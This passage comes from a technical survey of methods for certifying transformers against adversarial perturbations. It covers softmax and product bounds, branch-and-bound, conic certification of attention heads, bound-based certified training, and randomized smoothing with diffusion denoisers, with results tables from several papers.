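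Both methods use linear bounds for softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives curved bounds that follow the function more closely. One pair of bounds keeps the exponentials and the division as separate steps. The other first takes the logarithm of the attention weight, which turns the division into a subtraction, and then uses the fact that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex.

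Take two tokens whose scores can vary between −1 and 1. When both scores are 0, the first token's weight is exactly 0.5. The formulas give these bounds at that point:

| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Linear | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Curved, exponentials and division | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Curved, logarithm | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The linear upper bound is looser here than the plain interval. Wei and colleagues proved that the logarithm always gives the better of the two curved upper bounds. For the lower bounds, they proved this only for two tokens, but it usually held with more tokens in their numerical tests. The bound-propagation library auto_LiRPA now uses their bounds.

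GaLileo (2024) is a general method for deriving linear bounds on functions of several inputs, such as softmax. Its code isn't public, but *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reimplemented it for a test on synthetic attention layers at a radius of 0.02. With four tokens, the reimplementation certified 16.5% of cases, compared with 12.8% for the logarithm bounds. With 16 tokens, it certified 0.2% and the logarithm bounds certified none.

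### Splitting the problem into cases

When the first bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch-and-bound. It picks one intermediate value in the network, splits its range in two, and computes new bounds for each part. Narrower ranges allow tighter linear bounds. The verifier certifies the image once it has proved the margin positive in every part, or stops when time runs out.

Most earlier branch-and-bound verifiers could split only ReLU inputs, at zero. GenBaB, introduced in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), can split the inputs of any nonlinear operation, including products, divisions and exponentials. It looks up where to split in a precomputed table, which lists for each possible input range the point that leaves the least space between the upper and lower linear bounds. Building the table took about 12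 minutes for a vision transformer and is needed only once per model. To choose which input to split, GenBaB reuses linear bounds from the first pass to estimate how much each split would help.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four small vision transformers with one or two layers, which they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. They used an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and a time limit of 300 seconds per image. They removed images that plain CROWN could already certify or that an attack could break, and kept up to 100 of the rest. The table shows how many images each method certified.

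| Layers | Heads | Images | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without branching | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 56 |

These counts aren't certified accuracies, because the selection removed the images that were easiest or impossible to certify. Branching certified most of the remaining images, but little of the gain came from attention. When the verifier could split only the ReLU inputs, it certified 47, 70, 63 and 55 images on the four models. Splitting the other operations as well added only seven images in total.

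Shi and colleagues also ran GenBaB on three single-layer attention networks from Wei and colleagues, using 500 handwritten digits and a radius of 0.02. The next table gives the number of digits certified and, in the last column, the number that withstood an attack.

| Network | Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN without branching | GenBaB | Withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
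| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Big | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

The largest network withstood the attack on more digits than the others, but GenBaB could certify fewer than half of those digits. A larger attention network, even with a single layer, can be much harder to verify without being easier to attack.

### The exact optimum over score intervals

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solved one step of the calculation exactly. Each attention score lies in a known interval, and each token has a fixed number that measures how much attention to it would raise the margin. The verifier must compute the smallest possible attention-weighted average of these numbers. Earlier methods approximate softmax before taking the average, while their method, Vertex-Softmax, finds the minimum directly.

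Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's number. The average is therefore smallest when every token with a number below the average has its highest permitted score and every token with a number above it has its lowest. Once the program has sorted the tokens by their numbers, it only has to find where to switch from the highest scores to the lowest. For n tokens there are n + 1 places to try, so ViT-Base, with 197 tokens, has 198 candidates instead of 2¹⁹⁷ combinations. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of tokens.

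For example, suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 6, and all scores lie between −1 and 1. With every score at −1, the weighted average is 3. Raising the first score to 1 gives 1.64, raising the first two gives 1.79, and raising all three gives 3 again, so the minimum is 1.64. A similar search gives a maximum of 5.04. IBP bounds the average between 0.57 and 7.1, and this upper bound exceeds the largest of the three values. If all the values are 1, every candidate gives exactly 1, so Vertex-Softmax avoids the interval failure completely.

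No valid method that uses only the score intervals and these numbers can give a tighter bound. In the synthetic test, Vertex-Softmax certified 18.0% of the cases with four tokens and 0.7% with 16. With 32 or more tokens it certified none, although its bounds were still the tightest. Removing the error in softmax is therefore not enough to certify cases with many tokens.

The gains on small image classifiers were larger. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained single attention layers on handwritten digits and measured the share of correctly classified digits that they could certify in the ℓ∞ norm.

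| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

They also tested complete blocks with attention, a residual addition and an MLP, but no LayerNorm. For each rival class, the verifier computed one bound with CROWN and one with Vertex-Softmax and kept the tighter one. The next table gives certified accuracy over all test images used. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and they converted the CIFAR-10 images to greyscale.

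| Data | Width | Accuracy | ε | CROWN | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 32 | 70.8% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32 | 70.8% | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32 | 70.8% | 0.03 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 67.2% | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, grey | 32 | 34.6% | 0.005 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, grey | 32 | 34.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The certified accuracies are low for such small models, and doubling the width nearly halves the certified accuracy at a radius of 0.02. On a similar block trained on handwritten digits, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 seconds for CROWN alone. Sorting the tokens and trying the candidates took about 0.0002 seconds, and the rest was mostly spent computing the score intervals and the bounds for the other layers.

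Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared Vertex-Softmax with two slower methods on 24 problems with small attention blocks: α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds for each problem, and branch-and-bound with a limit of 600 seconds. With four tokens and a radius of 0.05, Vertex-Softmax certified 62.5% of the problems and the other two certified 50% each. Vertex-Softmax took 0.03 seconds per problem, α-CROWN took 1.5, and branch-and-bound took 268. But on a block with a residual addition and several heads, α-CROWN certified more at a radius of 0.03, 41.0% against 33.7% for Vertex-Softmax.

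The remaining looseness comes from treating related quantities as independent. Lowering a token's score may require one change to the image and lowering its value the opposite change, but the verifier combines the worst case of both. It also uses the worst case for each query separately, even if no single perturbation produces them all. The experiments used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so a strict certificate would also need to account for rounding error.

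### Blending two bounds for each product

The product bounds in CrownBaF aren't the only good choice. A second pair is equally tight on average over the permitted range:

xy ≤ c·x + b·y − b·c

xy ≥ d·x + b·y − b·d.

Each bound is exact along two edges of the range and loosest at the corner opposite the one where those edges meet, so the better choice depends on how later layers use the product. In the earlier example, the first upper bound limits qk − 3q to 1.25, which is the exact maximum, whereas the second gives 1.75. If the later layer computes qk − 2k instead, the second gives the exact maximum of 1.75 and the first gives 2.25.

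Using the smaller of the two upper bounds everywhere would be tighter, but the minimum of two linear functions isn't linear. Liu and colleagues rewrite it with ReLU. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper bounds, then

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Verifiers already have linear bounds for ReLU, which is at least α times its input for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting this bound gives (1 − α)·U₁ + α·U₂, a weighted average of the two upper bounds. When α is 0, this equals CrownBaF's bound. The method, BuFFeT, adjusts the α of every product by gradient descent until it proves the margin positive or reaches its step limit.

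Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten text classifiers with up to six layers, including two based on TinyBERT, a compact pretrained language model with four layers. With one layer, BuFFeT certified about the same radii as CrownBaF. Its radii were up to 3.6 times as large as CrownBaF's with six layers, and up to about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. Better product bounds therefore help more in deeper models, where errors can grow over more layers. On film reviews, BuFFeT took 16 minutes on average with six layers, about 86 times as long as CrownBaF.

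A faster version, with gains of up to 1.8 times, sets each α to 0 if the range of U₁ − U₂ extends further below zero than above it, and to 1 if it extends further above. But with the formulas in the paper, the range always extends equally far in both directions, by the product of the two factors' widths, so the rule never favours either bound. The paper's reported differences from CrownBaF must come from how the program breaks ties or from computing the range differently.

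The blend isn't new either, since Shi and colleagues had already built the same formula into α,β-CROWN without going through ReLU. Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT only with CrownBaF from 2020, so their results don't show whether BuFFeT improves on current verifiers. They also didn't test image models.

### Bounding a whole attention head at once

Ataei (2026) shows in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that exact verification of attention is hard because an uncertain query is multiplied by uncertain keys. If both can vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for two tokens. Once the scores can move by about 1, no efficient method can always approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's full range, unless P equals NP. Softmax doesn't cause the difficulty, since sorting finds the exact worst case when the scores lie in known intervals.

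If the query is fixed, one can compute the exact worst case quickly, because checking whether the output can exceed a given number splits into a separate check for each token. In a vision transformer, however, an attack on the pixels changes every query except the class token's in the first block.

For uncertain queries, Ataei's method treats the products as variables. It collects the token perturbations, the attention weights and all their pairwise products in one matrix. A valid matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. This condition links the products, so the solver can't set each one to its worst case separately. An exponential cone constraint represents the exponential in softmax. The resulting optimization problem is convex, and a standard solver can handle it.

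Ataei proved that the error of this bound shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, whereas the output moves in proportion to the radius. At small radii, the error is therefore very small compared with how far the output can move. This held on all 144 heads of the language model GPT-2 small. The table gives the median overestimate as a multiple of the output's range of movement when all five tokens that a head reads can vary.

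| Radius, relative to token length | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

At a radius of 1%, CROWN's error is more than twice the movement it is meant to bound, while the conic bound's error is about a tenth of that movement.

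Ataei's theory explains why adjusting the slopes in α-CROWN barely helps. A method that bounds one operation at a time adds up the worst cases of all the operations, even if they can't occur together. LayerNorm's variance is an example. If a token of width 768 can move up to a fixed ℓ2 distance, a large change in one entry limits the changes in the others. Bounding each entry separately ignores this limit and overestimates the quadratic part of the variance by a factor of 767.

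Ataei then measured the same effect on the nonlinear part of whole GPT-2 blocks' response to a perturbation. The theory predicted that methods of this kind would overestimate the nonlinear part by a median factor of 140. At small radii, CROWN's actual overestimates were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as predicted. This is a serious problem for verifying deep transformers, because each block passes its loose bounds on to the next.

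The conic bound is too slow to replace these methods. For one head and one query, it took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens and 382 seconds with 13. CROWN took about 0.02 seconds with five tokens. The conic bound's time grew roughly with the cube of the matrix size. A head in ViT-Base has the same dimensions as one in GPT-2 small but processes 197 tokens. If the trend continued, a single query would take about two weeks, and memory use would also grow enormously. Ataei's certificates cover only one head at a time, not a classifier's prediction, and the tests included no image model.

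### The size of the image transformers verified so far

GenBaB's largest vision transformer has two layers and six heads, and the verifier has a time limit of five minutes per image at a radius of 1/255. Havens and colleagues certified deeper, five-layer models with α,β-CROWN, but these models needed special layers to keep the tokens small, and verification succeeded only at a tiny ℓ2 radius.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, tests vision transformers at a similar scale. Its benchmark for them, introduced in 2023, uses two small CIFAR-10 models, one with two layers and one with three. α,β-CROWN, whose current version includes GenBaB, won the competition in 2023 and 2024.

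None of these verifiers has certified a model as large as ViT-Base, which has twelve blocks. Faster hardware would allow more branching, but the errors grow from block to block, and the number of cases to split grows with them. The models in these tests also had ordinary or adversarial training, which does nothing to keep the verifier's bounds tight. Using the bounds as a training loss can make a network much easier to verify.

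## Training small vision transformers on propagated bounds

Certified training, which puts a verifier's bounds into the training loss, gives convolutional networks strong ℓ∞ certificates. It has also worked for a small language transformer, but no image transformer trained this way seems to have come near the convolutional results.

### The bound-based loss

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss on the scores that a network gives each training image. Certified training lowers the same loss on the worst scores that could occur anywhere within the perturbation radius. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) introduced the version that uses IBP. For each rival class i, the program computes a lower bound mᵢ on the correct class's lead over all permitted perturbations, and uses these bounds as if they were the actual leads:

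loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)).

Since no permitted perturbation can make the leads smaller than this, the result is an upper bound on the worst possible loss.

Suppose the correct one of two classes leads by 2 on the original image, giving an ordinary loss of 0.13. If IBP only guarantees a lead above −1, the bound-based loss is 1.31. Training can lower the bound-based loss by increasing the lead or tightening the bound.

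Starting with the full radius rarely works. The initial bounds are so loose that the quickest way to lower the loss can be to make the network ignore its input. Training therefore raises ε gradually from zero, often over hundreds of passes through the data. Many recipes also start with the ordinary loss and gradually shift to

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · bound-based loss,

with κ falling from 1 to 0.

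### Why the loosest bounds often train best

CROWN-IBP computes bounds for the intermediate layers with IBP and uses linear relaxation only for the final bound. This takes longer when there are many classes, because each class needs its own linear bound. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, which introduced auto_LiRPA, by treating the loss as the network's only output, so the computation no longer grows with the number of classes. This let them train a network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, but it reached only 16.2% accuracy and 8.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255.

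On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their method raised a seven-layer convolutional network's certified accuracy from 30.4% with IBP to 33.4%. They used the linear bounds only in the earlier part of training, reducing the bounds' weight to zero as ε rose, and used IBP alone for more than half of the 2,000 passes. The tighter linear bounds therefore helped training reach a good starting point for IBP.

Methods that rely on tighter bounds have generally done worse than IBP. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that attributes this to harder optimization problems. CROWN's lower bound for ReLU illustrates one possible difficulty. When the input range includes both negative and positive values, CROWN uses either y = 0 or y = x, depending on which side of zero the range extends further. If the range changes from (−1, 0.99) to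 (−1, 1.01), the lower bound at an input of −1 jumps from 0 to −1. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps, which IBP's bounds don't have.

IBP training also changes the weights to make the IBP bounds tighter. Suppose two consecutive linear layers both have the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Together they double each input, so a box of half-width ε becomes one of half-width 2ε. IBP gives 4ε because it uses the absolute values of the weights in each layer, which prevents positive and negative paths from canceling.

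Mao and colleagues proved that IBP is exact for two linear layers only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If the layers have width d and no zero weights, at most 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix can then be chosen freely, or 127 of 4,096 for a width of 64. They found that IBP training brings ReLU networks close to meeting this condition, which makes them easy to certify but limits what they can compute.

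In *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, an IBP-trained network on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 55.99% at 2/255, almost equal to its 56.10% accuracy under attack. The certificates therefore covered almost every image that the network classified correctly under attack, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 67.49%.

Newer methods combine IBP with adversarial training to recover some of this accuracy. SABR first uses PGD to find a harmful perturbation, then propagates a smaller box around it. MTL-IBP propagates the full box but mixes the two losses:

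α · bound-based loss + (1 − α) · loss on the attacked image.

Neither loss is a strict upper bound on the worst case. The final certificates are still valid because a separate verifier computes them after training.

### What convolutional networks achieve in the ℓ∞ norm

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four of these methods on CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network usually used for such comparisons. They certified the results with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. For each method, the table gives the setting with the highest certified accuracy they list on CIFAR-10.

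| Method | Accuracy, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Accuracy, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 80.2% | 64.4% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |

The reference points for transformers are therefore about 64.5% at 2/255 and 35.4% at 8/255. Both are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's custom of using the test images to choose training settings. The results were worse when they used separate images to choose the settings.

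The hybrids help much more at the smaller radius. At 8/255, well-tuned IBP does as well as any later method, and the best certified accuracy has risen by only about two percentage points since 2020. The best weight for CROWN-IBP's linear bounds also depends on the radius. At 2/255, keeping more weight on them until the end of training improved certified accuracy, while at 8/255 the weight had to fall almost to zero.

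### A language transformer trained against word substitutions

Xu and colleagues also trained a transformer on propagated bounds. It had to classify film reviews from the SST-2 collection as positive or negative, even if an attacker replaced up to six words with similar ones. Earlier work such as *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) had used IBP against this kind of attack, but on simpler networks.

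The permitted substitutes came from each word's eight nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart. A language model then removed substitutes that made the sentence much less likely. The transformer had one layer, four attention heads and a width of 64, and it read at most 32 tokens. Its LayerNorm subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation.

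A word substitution has no natural radius, so Xu and colleagues blended the vectors of the original word and its substitute, weighting the substitute by ε and the original by 1 − ε. They raised ε from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, then trained for another 15. The table gives accuracy on unchanged reviews and certified accuracy when an attacker may replace one or six words.

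| Training | Bounds used for certification | Unchanged | 1 word | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | IBP | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| IBP | IBP | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Linear bounds, then IBP | Linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

Bound-based training doubled certified accuracy against six substitutions and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 3.5 points. Certified accuracy barely depends on the number of words replaced because the IBP calculation does not account for the limit on substitutions, so the last passes trained the model as if an attacker could replace every word. When Xu and colleagues instead used linear bounds throughout and trained against a single substitution, certified accuracy fell from 77.0% for one replaced word to 73.9% for six.

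This shows that softmax attention doesn't by itself prevent bound-based training. An LSTM, an older type of language network without attention, reached 76.6% on the same test, slightly less than the transformer.

The task is much easier than certifying an image classifier, though, because it has two classes and the model has a single layer. Training may also shrink the perturbation. If it adjusts the word vectors, as is common, it can move the vectors of synonyms closer together, whereas training an image classifier can't change how far an attacker may move the pixels.

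### Image transformers with an IBP loss

For images, the closest equivalent seems to be one of two small transformers that the α,β-CROWN team built for the 2023 verification competition. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes how the team trained them on CIFAR-10.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
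| Patch width | 16 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Main training method | PGD | PGD |
| Weight of the IBP loss | 0 | 0.01 |
| Training radius | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The second model's loss resembles MTL-IBP, which also mixes adversarial training with an IBP loss. A weight of 0.01 isn't unusually small for such a mixture, since Kaulen and colleagues tried MTL-IBP weights as low as one millionth. The competition report gives no certified accuracy for either model. Comparing the two models also can't isolate the effect of the IBP loss, because they differ in depth, patch size and training radius too.

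Even a perfect verifier couldn't raise the certified accuracy of these models to the level of convolutional networks. The second model classifies only 62.2% of unperturbed images correctly, which is less than CNN7's certified accuracy of 64.5% at 2/255.

Other small vision transformers in verification research were trained without a bound-based loss. Shi and colleagues trained theirs adversarially because networks without robust training are so easy to attack that they could be verified only at much smaller radii.

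The results for handwritten digits in *CTBENCH* show that a bound-based loss can make a network much easier to certify. A PGD-trained network kept 98.97% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.1, but a verifier given 1,000 seconds per digit certified none of the first ten. An IBP-trained network had almost the same accuracy under attack, 98.27%, and a certified accuracy of 98.26%.

By comparison, the single-block transformers of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi reached only 15.0% certified accuracy on grey CIFAR-10 images, at a radius of about 1.3/255. No image transformer trained with IBP, CROWN-IBP or a hybrid loss seems to have a published certified accuracy close to CNN7's.

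### What might be holding transformers back

The most useful experiment would be to train one small vision transformer with IBP and change its parts one at a time. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the evidence on each possible obstacle is indirect.

IBP does not enforce that softmax attention weights sum to 1. If many tokens have equal values and every score can move by s in either direction, IBP can therefore overestimate the output by a factor of up to about exp(2s). Keeping this error below 10% requires s to be below 0.05, so the loss would favour attention scores that hardly change within the perturbation radius.

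Softmax could also saturate. If two tokens' scores can each vary between −s and s, the upper limit on an attention weight rises at a rate of 0.21 per unit of s when s is 1, but only 0.00009 when s is 5. When the ranges are that wide, narrowing them slightly barely lowers the loss, so training gets almost no signal to narrow them. Raising ε slowly may prevent this, and the language transformer evidently trained without getting stuck.

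Softmax may cause trouble when training an image transformer on bounds, but this is still conjecture. The related measurements come from verification. On tiny attention models, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solved the softmax step exactly, which tightened the bound by 0.048 on average. The remaining error was 0.205, and 0.157 of it came from bounding the values separately from the scores. The softmax relaxation was therefore not the main source of looseness, at least in those models.

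IBP gives loose bounds for LayerNorm's division because it bounds the numerator and divisor separately. If a token's standard deviation can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, IBP pairs the largest numerator with the smallest divisor, even if no image produces both. The language transformer avoided this by leaving out the division, and the competition transformers used batch normalization instead, which multiplies each channel by a fixed number after training.

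Xu and colleagues report that leaving out LayerNorm's division makes transformers easier to verify with similar accuracy, but they don't compare bound-based training with and without it. There is evidence that batch normalization improves certified training of convolutional networks, partly because it balances the numbers of active and inactive ReLUs. It is unknown how much LayerNorm affects bound-trained transformers.

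*Initialization.* Mao and colleagues proved that, in linear networks with random initial weights, the looseness of IBP's bounds grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. For example, with random square matrices of width 64, scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector, IBP overestimates the size of the output box by a factor of about 6 for two layers and 41 for three. At width 768, the factors are about 22 and 490.

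Convolutional networks start with the same problem, but training largely overcomes it. Kaulen and colleagues note that specialized initial weights, combined with an added penalty, have also shortened the period over which ε must rise. The problem could be worse for transformers because they are deeper. A three-block transformer passes its tokens through at least twelve weight matrices in a row (value, output and two MLP matrices per block), while CNN7 has seven layers. But the proof doesn't cover attention or residual additions, so applying it to transformers is conjecture.

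Xu and colleagues measured the memory needed to train a seven-layer convolutional network on batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary training took 4.4 GB and IBP took 7.1 GB. Training with linear bounds took 10.3 GB with their faster loss and 20.5 GB without it. They don't report memory figures for transformers.

The increase could be much larger for attention. Ordinary attention sums the products of queries and keys as it computes them, but IBP needs lower and upper bounds on each product before summing, so a simple implementation stores them all. A ViT-Base block has about 60 million products, so storing one four-byte bound for each takes 240 MB per image, and the total grows with the square of the number of tokens.

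This is an estimate, and a better program could avoid storing everything at once. It also can't explain the lack of results for small models, because a CIFAR-10 image cut into 8 × 8 pixel patches has only 16 patches, or 256 pairs, compared with 38,809 pairs of tokens in ViT-Base.

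## Certifying large pretrained models with random noise

Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of a model's predictions on noisy copies of an image, has certified transformers with hundreds of millions of parameters on full-size ImageNet photographs. Bound propagation has handled only image transformers with a few blocks.

### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. A program computes a certificate in four steps:

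1. It makes many copies of the image and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
2. The classifier labels each copy, and the most frequent label is the prediction.
3. From the vote count, the program computes a lower bound p on the probability that a random noisy copy gets this label. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9%.
4. If p is above 1/2, the certified ℓ2 radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise the program abstains.

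Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1 for a probability of about 0.84.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". The lower bound p is about 0.89, Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.23, or about 0.61. (Choosing the top label from the same votes would bias the estimate, so programs usually choose it with a separate batch of about 100 copies.)

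The proof works because an attack that moves the image by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the "cat" copies from the rest. In the example, this boundary is 1.23 standard deviations from the image. A perturbation of length 0.3 moves the image 0.6 standard deviations closer to the boundary, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.89 to 0.73. At a length of 0.61, the probability reaches 0.5. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is valid if p is all one knows about the classifier.

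The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so it applies to models with attention. The function that maps an image to Φ⁻¹ of the top label's probability under the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The noise therefore gives a finite constant for any depth and any number of tokens, even though dot-product attention has none on its own.

### A denoiser in front of a pretrained transformer

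Most classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noise. Their best ImageNet model had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. Denoised smoothing, a method from 2020, avoids retraining by placing a denoising network before an existing classifier. The proof treats the two networks as a single classifier, so the certificate is valid even if the denoiser makes mistakes. But poor denoising reduces the votes for the correct class, and the original version had a certified accuracy of only 33% at the same radius.

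Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they learn to do this at many noise levels. At step t, the model expects an image multiplied by √αₜ plus noise of variance 1 − αₜ. The program therefore finds the step at which

(1 − αₜ) / αₜ = σ²,

multiplies the noisy image by √αₜ, and runs the diffusion model once.

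A diffusion model normally generates a picture in many steps, but each step adds new noise and can introduce details that weren't in the original. Using one step gives a blurrier image that is easier to classify correctly. A more advanced sampler without this added noise did better than the one-step method, but it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-Large, a 305-million-parameter vision transformer, without changing either model. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 test images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

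| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The 54.3% at radius 1 is more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%, though BEiT also had additional pretraining data. Without noise or denoising, BEiT classifies 88.6% of images correctly, so even the lowest noise level lowers accuracy by about six points.

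Transformers also do well with this method compared with convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, an unmodified ViT-Base reached 63.0% certified accuracy and a convolutional Wide-ResNet reached 55.7%. After fine-tuning on denoised images, these rose to 65.5% and 63.8%. The ViT was pretrained on far more images, so these results don't show that its architecture is better.

### One noise level or several

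More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognize. Papers often report the best result at each radius, which can come from different noise levels. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1 come from two different classifiers, and a user has to choose one.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that σ can vary from image to image if it stays constant within the certified radius around each image. They train a second network to choose σ and also use smoothing to certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and the two failure probabilities are added together.

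Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead improved the classifier, a BEiT-v2 Base model with 87 million parameters. During fine-tuning, they adjusted the noise to make the denoised image especially hard to classify. The table compares ImageNet results.

| Method | Noise σ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
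| Carlini and colleagues | Best for each radius | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Best for each radius | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.5 or 1.0, chosen per image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues' figures are the highest of the three, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images. Their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points, wide enough to include Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%. Their method also beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 to 7 points at these radii in their own tests, which is better evidence for it.

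Choosing σ per image has a limited advantage. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, an unmodified classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% of images at the first three radii, more than their adaptive model did. The adaptive model did better only at radius 2, which a σ of 0.5 can't reach with 10,000 copies.

### Noise inside the transformer

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* adds noise right after the patch embedding, whose spectral norm it holds at 1. All the attention layers come after the noise, so the proof needs no bound on them.

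When the noise was added after the first attention block instead, accuracy on house-number digits stayed the same at every noise level because the network had learned to compensate for the noise. This setup gave no certificate, since the attention block had no bound.

The method's certificates are weak so far. A small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 64.3% at a radius of 0.03, whereas Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-Base reached 79.3% at the larger radius of 0.25. The method uses a looser proof than that of Cohen and colleagues.

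In an ImageNet experiment that added noise in a separate network before the classifier, the choice of classifier had little effect on how much accuracy was lost. At a medium noise level, accuracy fell by 4.2 points for ViT-Base and 4.1 for the convolutional Inception-v3. These accuracies were measured under noise and are not certified.

### Certificates against patches

An attacker who puts a sticker on an object completely changes a small region of the image, and the size of that change can exceed any ℓ2 radius in the tables above. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, certify against such patches by masking the image instead of adding noise. They show the classifier one vertical strip at a time, with everything else masked, and take a vote over all strip positions. The classifier first has to learn to recognize images from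 strips.

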